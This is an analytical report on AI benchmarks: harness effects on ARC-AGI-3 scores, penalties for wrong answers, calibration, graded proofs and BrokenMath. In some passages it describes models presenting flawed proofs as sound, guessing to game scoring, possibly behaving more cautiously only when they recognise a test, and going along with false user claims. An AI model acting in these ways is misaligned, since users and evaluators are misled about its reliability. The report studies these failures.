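ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public environments, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The foundation uses the semi-private set to test commercial models through their developers' online services. This sends the games to those companies' computers, which creates a small risk of a leak. The foundation reserves the fully private set for its own competition and shares it with very few partners.

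In ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles outnumbered private ones by about ten to one. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made more private games than public ones, and made the private games harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. They also tested the games for novelty, treating two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

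The official leaderboard never includes scores on the public games. To show why, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where entrants report their own results, lists its "Human Intelligence Harness" at 95.3% on the public set and a general-purpose agent harness adapted to the games at 5.2%.

### From under 1% to 62.7% in six months

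In May 2025, the best systems solved about 3% of ARC-AGI-2. By December, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that the company Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro to refine the model's answers repeatedly. The best verified score reached 92.5% in July 2026.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. At its release in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. If each game had five levels, a model would get about that much by matching human efficiency on the first level of four of the 55 semi-private games and completing nothing else. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September under the same general conditions. Such a rapid rise isn't unusual, since most benchmarks now last only months, according to *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* from Epoch AI, a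 research institute that tracks AI progress.

### Wider ability or practice with the format

The foundation itself believes that developers' training data covered ARC-AGI-1 and 2 closely enough to weaken the tests, whether or not the developers intended this. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an easy way to get such coverage, which is a form of training on the test task. A developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, few rules in the hidden set will be wholly new to the model.

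The foundation's direct evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI puzzles reach a model as grids of digits, and the prompt didn't name the benchmark or give the colour for each digit. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. Two different colours picked at random from the ten would both be right once in 90 tries, so the model had almost certainly seen ARC-AGI material.

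But this is weak evidence about the score. The public puzzles and their colour code have been online since 2019, so any model trained on a large part of the web has probably seen them. The remark doesn't show that the model had seen a hidden puzzle, that Google had trained it on invented ones, or that either had raised its score. Measuring the effect would require comparing, for instance, two copies of a model, only one of which had been trained on such puzzles.

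The 2025 competition shows more clearly how much practice can achieve. The winning team, from NVIDIA, generated artificial puzzles, trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on them, and let it keep learning during the test. The model solved 24% of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, whereas the best systems in May of that year had solved only about 3% of the benchmark. Keeping the puzzles private ruled out recall of the answers, but a small model specialised in the format could still do far better than larger general ones. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the difference between them only roughly measures how much the specialised training helped.

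Results on a new format might separate general ability from practice. At the same reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. The gap may mean that some of its skill was specific to ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles, but ARC-AGI-3's games also require exploration and a long memory, and their scoring penalises wasted moves. A model that had practised neither format could therefore also show a large gap.

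Practice may also explain part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3. Developers have had 25 public games to imitate since March. The foundation says it will discount such preparation on its official leaderboard "to the extent possible", but it cannot inspect the companies' training data. However, the hidden games differ from the public ones and Astra handled them efficiently, which suggests wider ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) also reports that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ends. This is a single success reported by the model's developer, and the game's predecessor was well known.

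These results most likely reflect both ability and practice, but nobody outside the companies can work out from the published scores how much each contributed. A model that had only memorised answers could not have produced these results.

### One model, two scores

On the day of Astra's release, ARC Prize published two results for it on the semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both used the same model but with different harnesses.

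With the Standard harness, every company's model gets the same simple interface. After each move, the model receives the new state of the game and the notes it chose to write in its earlier replies. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the developer's own memory features for the model. For Astra, these features carry the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the conversation when it gets too long (OpenAI calls this summarising "compaction").

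GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test. In July, OpenAI reported that it had examined the model's games and found two problems with the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from the record of moves and its own brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell only about 42 frames fit. A person takes about 50 actions to complete one level of a public game, so a model that took as many would no longer have access to its first moves.

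When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The 38.3% isn't comparable to the official 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier, because official scores come from the harder hidden games. If the two settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's official score in the same proportion, it would have risen from 7.8% to about 22%.

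ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels, so the 37-point gap between them does not exactly measure the effect of the harness. At equal effort, the Provider Adapter added 36 points at the maximum setting and more than 80 at the low one. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run with the adapter cost about $18,800, while the 62.7% run with the Standard harness cost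 about $26,100.

With the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than with reasoning switched off. ARC Prize does not explain why. One possibility is that a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. If so, Astra did worse at low effort because the harness discarded useful thoughts in its private reasoning.

### What OpenAI and ARC Prize claimed

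OpenAI reported the 99.9% in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, and said that Astra had reached the limit of what ARC-AGI-3 can measure. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the press conference that people might later date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about this time and perhaps to this model.

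ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra a "step-function change" but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had also said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, cited this figure in OpenAI's launch post as evidence of human parity on the benchmark, without mentioning the harness.

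TNW also objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a comparison its own launch coverage had repeated. Astra's score comes from the Provider Adapter, while Sol's comes from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase over Sol.

Live Science reported in October 2026 that researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation and described the Provider Adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rivals. ARC Prize's account doesn't support the claim about prompt optimisation on ARC-AGI-3. It attributes the difference to general memory features and mentions no special instructions for the games. The claim about the adapter has more substance, because a rival cannot use OpenAI's memory features with its own model. But ARC Prize defines the adapter by the features each provider has designed, so a rival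 could use its own features.

### The model alone or the product people use

The Standard harness makes it possible to compare models from different companies. With a custom harness, some of the credit for a score may belong to the people who wrote the harness. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set. On a variant of one game, TR87, a harness from Duke University raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, the score was 0% with and without it. These are two selected games, but they show that a harness can greatly raise a model's score on one unfamiliar task and not raise it at all on another.

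The foundation also argues that a truly general system should be able to work with a bare interface. The people in its trials solved the games without written strategies or outside tools.

People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, but under the Standard harness, a model with hidden reasoning loses its earlier thinking except for what it writes in its notes. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and sells them that way in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. On this view, the simple interface handicaps some models more than others. OpenAI had a commercial reason to argue this, as it published its analysis five days after a competitor took the lead, but its experiment and a later one by ARC Prize both found a large effect.

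Chollet accepts much of the argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but considers general settings that any customer can turn on fair. He acknowledges that companies may then compete under different conditions, and thinks this is acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

That distinction seems right, because a memory feature that works for every long task is part of what a customer buys, whereas a strategy for grid games is not. ARC Prize now reports labelled results for both harnesses. But its Astra post gives adapter scores only for Astra, so readers can't tell from it whether a rival model would have gained as much from its own memory features. The more relevant result for a customer is the one that matches their own set-up. A company that connects Astra to its own software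 without keeping the reasoning may get something closer to the Standard result, which is why OpenAI advises developers to use its newer interface.

### Harness and provider effects on other benchmarks

Puzzle games that require a long memory may be an extreme case. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a more ordinary test, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. Epoch AI found that the harness matters most for weaker models. A gap of a few points between the scores two companies announce may therefore reflect their harnesses rather than their models.

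The set-up matters less when the model only has to answer a question. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures when running an OpenAI open model on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance alone could produce on such a small test.

The company that runs a model can also affect its score. Anyone may host an open model and sell access, and Epoch AI found differences between providers for every open model it tested. Some providers cut answers short or returned empty ones, and others rejected requests because of heavy traffic. When the testers reached Amazon's service through an intermediary, the setting for reasoning effort was not passed on, so a model performed the same at all three effort levels. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one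 on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after three retries as wrong answers, which it does not normally do when it publishes scores. This makes the differences between providers larger than the differences in what the models can do. The stricter count is arguably better for judging dependability in use, because a customer whose request fails gets no answer. But it is misleading for comparing models, especially soon after a release, when providers' software has the most faults and demand for independent scores is greatest.

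## SimpleQA: similar accuracy with very different error rates

Accuracy scores normally treat a missing answer like a mistake, as Epoch AI did with failed requests. SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, counts the two separately. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a model should ideally get as many questions right as possible while giving few wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's smaller models on the test. The last two columns below rescore them, subtracting one point or three for each wrong answer:

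| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

The older model, o4-mini, is two percentage points ahead on accuracy, but only 24% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Per 100 questions, o4-mini gave 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. A penalty of more than 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) per wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

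### When a guess pays

If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model with probability q of answering a question correctly earns q points on average by answering and zero by abstaining. Guessing therefore never lowers the expected score. Even a random guess at someone's birthday raises it, although the guess will be wrong about 364 times in 365.

If a wrong answer costs w points, the average value of answering is

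q − w(1 − q)

which is above zero only when q is greater than w/(1 + w). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post, suggest choosing the required confidence t first and setting the penalty to t/(1 − t). Substituting this for w gives w/(1 + w) = t, so answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, an answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

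Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions, as some school exams state the penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty is hidden, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and no imperfect model can be best at every level of caution. Stating it allows one strategy to be best at every threshold t, which is to answer when the chance of being right is above t and otherwise abstain. Testers can then vary t and check whether the model's errors change as they should.

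### Why an extra test may not be enough

Hallucinations are plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist partly because the most influential benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10, but its scale may still put "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

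When answers are marked only right or wrong, a model that admits ignorance will score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that another hallucination test will help much, and want the established benchmarks to change their scoring. They note that one test is enough to discourage a habit like opening replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other benchmarks, whereas a model that stops guessing loses points on most of them.

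The derivation proves what a system should do to maximise its score, but not how much real models guess because developers pursue high scores. A developer can resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though the model was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Asking a model not to guess doesn't always stop it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

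### Where false answers begin

During pretraining, a language model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. A large model rarely makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but there is no pattern from which it could work out a birthday. OpenAI compares this to predicting pets' birthdays from their photographs, which no program could do even after training on millions of labelled examples.

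Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound by considering an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will also produce false ones. Apart from some correction terms, the rate at which a model produces false statements is at least twice the rate at which it misjudges statements from an equal mixture of valid and false ones.

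For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the bound is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If many birthdays appear only once, the training data probably leaves out many others. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derived a version of this bound, and the 2025 paper extends it to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know".

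The bound applies to a well-calibrated model that has had only pretraining. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would imitate its training text poorly. Later training can teach a model to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. For example, a program that answered questions using a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" when neither had the answer, would never hallucinate.

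Models can also give false answers because they reason poorly. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Better reasoning can fix this kind of error, but it can't help a model give a birthday it never learned.

### A benchmark that subtracts points for errors

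*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis that penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous ones. The models have no search tools and are instructed to answer only if confident. Another language model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

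The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus, at 36%, had the highest net score because it gave fewer wrong answers.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a revised version without the questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists different leaders for net score and accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Carbon is not among the top three.

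The published figures are enough to work out the share of wrong answers, and from that the score with a penalty of 3:

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 5 | −58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 53% | 40% | 13 | −67 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 2 |
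| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 59% | 5% | 54 | 45 |

The two versions contain different questions, so the table doesn't measure progress between them. On the 2026 version, Fable 5.1 scored nine points higher than Carbon on accuracy but gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

With a one-point penalty, a model can still guess often and score well. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon after the launch, mainly through its high accuracy. It gave wrong answers to about 40% of the questions. With a penalty of 3, it would have ranked below Claude 4.1 Opus.

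Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. By this definition o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 75/76, or 99%, whereas OpenAI reports 75% because it divides by all questions. A model that knows little can still have a low rate if it abstains often. In June 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably didn't know most of the answers and abstained on nearly all of those questions.

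General ability does not guarantee a good net score. Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that scores below the leading models on most tests, did better than the more capable Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI suggests a possible reason in its post. A model that knows no Māori can easily say so when asked a question in Māori, but a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

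Artificial Analysis has partly acted on Kalai and colleagues' advice to change the main scoreboards. In version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of language models, it replaced MMLU-Pro and two other tests with AA-Omniscience and several others, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in version 5.0.1. Wrong answers can now lower a model's overall rating, although Kalai and colleagues had wanted to rescore the established tests rather than add new ones.

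### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Testers can also have the model answer every question and give its confidence in each answer, as in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. They group the answers by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share that was right, and combine the gaps into a root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps extra weight. A model that gave 90% confidence for every answer and got 40% right would have an error of 50 points. Scale AI publishes the calibration errors but ranks the models by accuracy.

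The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces some of Scale AI's results from 18 February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model in that selection, with 45.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 50 points. Claude Opus 4.6 had 34.4% and 46 points, and GPT-5 Pro had 31.6% and 49 points. Ranked by calibration, Gemini would drop from first to third, though the differences in calibration error are small. Llama 4 Maverick did far worse on both measures, with 5.7% and 83 points.

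Llama may have a higher calibration error than the leaders only because it gets fewer questions right, not because it is worse at recognising its mistakes. A model that always claims 90% confidence has a calibration error of about 84 points if it gets 6% right and 44 points if it gets 46% right. A better test of self-knowledge is whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

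Mistakes in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partially replicated the finding. If 30% are wrong, someone who answered all of those questions correctly and with complete confidence would score 70% and have a calibration error of 30 points.

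### Adapting to a penalty

Developers can also adapt a model to a penalty, most simply by making it abstain from every question. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have earned a net score of 0 on AA-Omniscience and fourth place among the 36 original models. No model came close to this, as every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. The top score on the revised version is 54, so a model that always abstained would now be far behind the leader.

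Abstaining at random also raises any negative score. If o4-mini skipped a random half of the SimpleQA questions, it would get about 12% right and 37.5% wrong, and its score with a penalty of 1 would rise from −51 to about −25. It would be no better at identifying which questions it could answer correctly, and would still be right on only 24% of those it answered. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it answered and got almost as many right overall as o4-mini, so its abstentions were probably not random. A penalised score is therefore easier to interpret if the tester also publishes accuracy on attempted questions.

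A developer could also train a model to be careful only when it recognises a test. AA-Omniscience tells models that abstaining is better than answering wrongly, but few people write this when they ask a question. A model could learn to abstain when it sees this instruction and guess otherwise. Testers could check for this by asking the same questions with and without the instruction.

Artificial Analysis checks for one kind of adaptation, memorising the questions, by publishing some of them and keeping the rest private. Across 86 models, the net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so memorising the public questions seems to have helped very little. But this check can't detect training on similar questions, and neither can the comparisons of old and new test items.

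### How cautious a model should be

A high penalty can make a model withhold useful answers. Suppose it has a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. With a penalty of 3, it scores best by abstaining on all of them, which avoids 30 wrong answers but also withholds 70 right ones. This could be sensible for questions about drug doses, but someone trying to remember a film title would rather have the guesses, because she will recognise the right one.

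Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for a mistake would reflect the harm it does, which depends on the question, the application and the user. They consider such penalties impractical for a general benchmark, and would settle for somewhat arbitrary thresholds if the instructions state them. Their three categories also don't distinguish serious errors from minor ones, and are a poor fit for answers that are useful but vague, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday.

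The choice of penalty can change a ranking a great deal. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a second-hand table whose figures for the two small models match OpenAI's, gives the shares of right and wrong answers for seven OpenAI models without web access. The last two columns again apply the penalties:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
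| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 15 | −65 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 8 | −84 |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | −1 | −95 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | −8 | −112 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | −4 | −56 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | −20 | −82 |

With a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking stays first. With a penalty of 3, gpt-5-thinking-mini moves from sixth to first, and gpt-5-thinking-nano, which got 11% right, moves from last to third, just ahead of o3, which got 54% right. Few people who need facts would choose nano over o3 because of this ranking.

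Rescoring old results with a penalty of 3 is also unfair, because the models' instructions didn't mention the penalty. If they had, o3 might have abstained more often and scored much better. Testers can check this by running the same questions at several stated thresholds. If they publish the shares of right, wrong and missing answers at each threshold, buyers can apply whatever penalty suits their use.

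Abstaining is also less of a drawback when the system can send the question elsewhere. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of Jackson and colleagues' questions right, but its hallucination rate was just 26%. They suggest it may suit a system that uses a search tool for questions the model can't answer.

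## Mathematics: correct final answers and sound proofs

Most mathematics benchmarks, including GSM1k, check only the final answer. GSM1k's new problems could therefore expose memorised answers but not faulty reasoning. Mathematicians want a proof, a chain of steps that establishes a result in every case. Since 2025 several groups have graded the proofs that language models write, and some models with excellent final-answer scores have done very badly.

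### Six olympiad problems marked by experts

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, asks only for final answers, which are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Students who do well can qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where they must write full proofs. By spring 2025 the leading models were approaching full marks on the AIME. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave 11 models the six problems from that year's USAMO. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, to avoid testing models that had trained on the problems.

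Each model tried every problem four times. The four graders had been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each problem out of 7 points, for a maximum total of 42. They did not know which model had written which proof, though the anonymity was incomplete for five models added later.

The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3, o3 got 9.1 and o4-mini got 8.0, mostly from the two easiest problems. The other seven models got 2 points or fewer, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks.

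The graders recorded the first mistake in each solution, which was most often flawed logic, such as a step that did not follow from the one before. o3-mini often skipped essential steps by labelling them "trivial", and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the graders could not find. Most models were good at algebra and arithmetic. The models almost always presented failed solutions as correct, whereas people who fail an olympiad problem usually know it. The notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 at the second problem, where its answer stated that it had no rigorous solution.

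### How a right answer can lack a proof

The fifth USAMO problem shows how this happens. It takes a row of Pascal's triangle, raises each number to the power k, adds the results and divides by n + 1, where n is the number of the row. The task is to find every positive k for which this gives a whole number in every row. Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, so the result there is

(2 + 2^k)/3

which is 4/3 for k = 1, 2 for k = 2, 10/3 for k = 3 and 6 for k = 4. Only even values of k work in this row, and checking a few more rows turns up no exception. "All even numbers" is therefore a natural guess, and it is correct.

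Row 2 rules out every odd k. But for even k, the solver has checked only a few of the infinitely many rows, and the hard part is showing that none of the others fails. A final-answer benchmark would give the guess full marks. Under the olympiad's rules, no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem. QwQ's solution correctly concluded that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but its argument earned no points, and it then gave the final answer as "2".

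Petrov and colleagues connect this last mistake to training that rewards models for a correct final answer in a marked box. Guessing from small cases is a good strategy under that reward. It takes some skill, since a random guess on the AIME has only a one in a thousand chance of being right. A high AIME score therefore reflects mathematical ability, but it doesn't show whether the model can justify what it claims.

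### Olympiad results since then

In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini earned 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score, at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world contest for school students. The IMO's president confirmed the score in a statement published by Google DeepMind (2025). The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. OpenAI also announced a gold-medal performance, but according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), it had not entered the contest and had evaluated its model itself. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem, and its developers described this to Scientific American as progress against hallucination.

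The organisers of the Putnam, an American contest for university students, marked six AI entries in December 2025. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the best, a DeepSeek model in a special harness, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three students. The paper comes from MathArena, a project that tests models on newly held contests and is run by the Zurich and Sofia group behind *Proof or Bluff?*. An earlier paper from the project, *MathArena* (2025), covered over 50 models and 162 problems from seven contests of that year.

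MathArena also marked models' proofs for the USAMO of March 2026. This was its own grading, not the olympiad's:

| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |

The evidence for the 2026 IMO is unofficial. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 42 from graders who did not know which model wrote each proof. The cutoff for gold was 29.

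So the gap of early 2025 did not reveal a lasting limit of language models, at least for olympiad proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* had suggested that existing training methods might be insufficient for such proofs. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that models were already close to being able to write them. Its author had written in March 2025 that models like o3-mini had much of the raw material for these problems and probably needed only minor improvements. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a month after the 2026 USAMO, so the contest problems could conceivably have entered its training data. The Putnam result is less likely to be contaminated, because the organisers supplied the problems at the time of the contest.

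The warning about final-answer scores has held up better. Gemini was 3.5 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on final answers but about 21 points behind on proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 beat DeepSeek-v4-Pro on answers but not on proofs. One USAMO problem is worth almost 17 percentage points, and *Beyond Benchmarks* cautions that such small contests can't reliably rank models. The three-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 therefore means very little, but Claude Opus 4.6 trailed both by the equivalent of about three problems.

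### Who marks the proofs

Expert marking is slow, so researchers would like to use language models as graders, but in 2025 this worked badly. o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the experts gave them 0.9. Its highest mark, 23.8, went to QwQ, which the experts gave 1.2. o4-mini's marks were closer to the experts' but were biased towards proofs by models from OpenAI, its developer.

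Newer graders are much better, though still uneven. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 47.0%, the same score human graders gave them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave those proofs 66.1%, and it gave its own proofs 85.7%, compared with 74.4% from human graders. MathArena therefore used a panel of three models, normally took the lowest of their marks, and then had people review every solution. The panel's marks were nearly identical to the final ones. Some of that agreement arose because the reviewers could read the panel's explanations. On the two geometry problems, the reviewers also assumed that the panel had found every relevant error.

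Blind marking by outside experts is stronger evidence. MathArena submitted AI solutions to the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer competition, a Hungarian contest for university students, and the official jury did not know a machine had written them. This was possible because students also submit their work as PDFs. The Putnam graders knew they were marking AI proofs, but not which model had produced each one. Blind marking prevents bias for or against a named system, but a clear style may still influence the grader. MathArena's reviewers consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow.

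Research problems are even harder to grade. For a test in June 2026, paid experts spent two days at Harvard grading proofs, work that normally takes half a year or more for a single proof, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to fix. Some proofs were so borderline that the final scores were slightly uncertain.

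### Proofs of false statements

An examiner can also ask for a proof of a false statement. To build *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) collected more than 600 contest problems from 2025 and had GPT-5-mini use official or community solutions to turn them into plausible but false statements. For example, the second USAMO problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none. An IMO medallist checked and refined the statements, leaving 504.

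A model passes if it points out that the statement is false or at least proves the correct version, and fails if it offers a proof of the false one. The researchers call this failure sycophancy, meaning a tendency to go along with what the user says. GPT-5-mini classified the responses by majority vote over three runs, and it agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250.

| Model | Original problems solved | False statements "proved" |
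|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 29.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 51.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 48.4% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.2% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 65.1% |

DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost the same share of the original problems, but DeepSeek accepted false statements nearly twice as often. A user who saw only their accuracy would have no reason to expect this difference.

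Lack of ability explains some of these failures. Among the proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" 47.7% of the false statements when it had failed to solve the original problem, and 21.5% when it had solved the original. Deference to the user also contributes. When Petrov and colleagues told the models to check whether a statement was true before proving it, DeepSeek's failure rate fell by 34 percentage points. Asking two Qwen models how confident they were, and choosing among their answers on that basis, helped little or not at all.

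BrokenArXiv, a newer MathArena test, does the same with statements from research papers published between February and April 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 71.7%, but GPT-5.4 scored only 37.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. GPT-5.4 had scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO, so a model can be excellent at proving true statements and still be unreliable when asked about statements that may be false.

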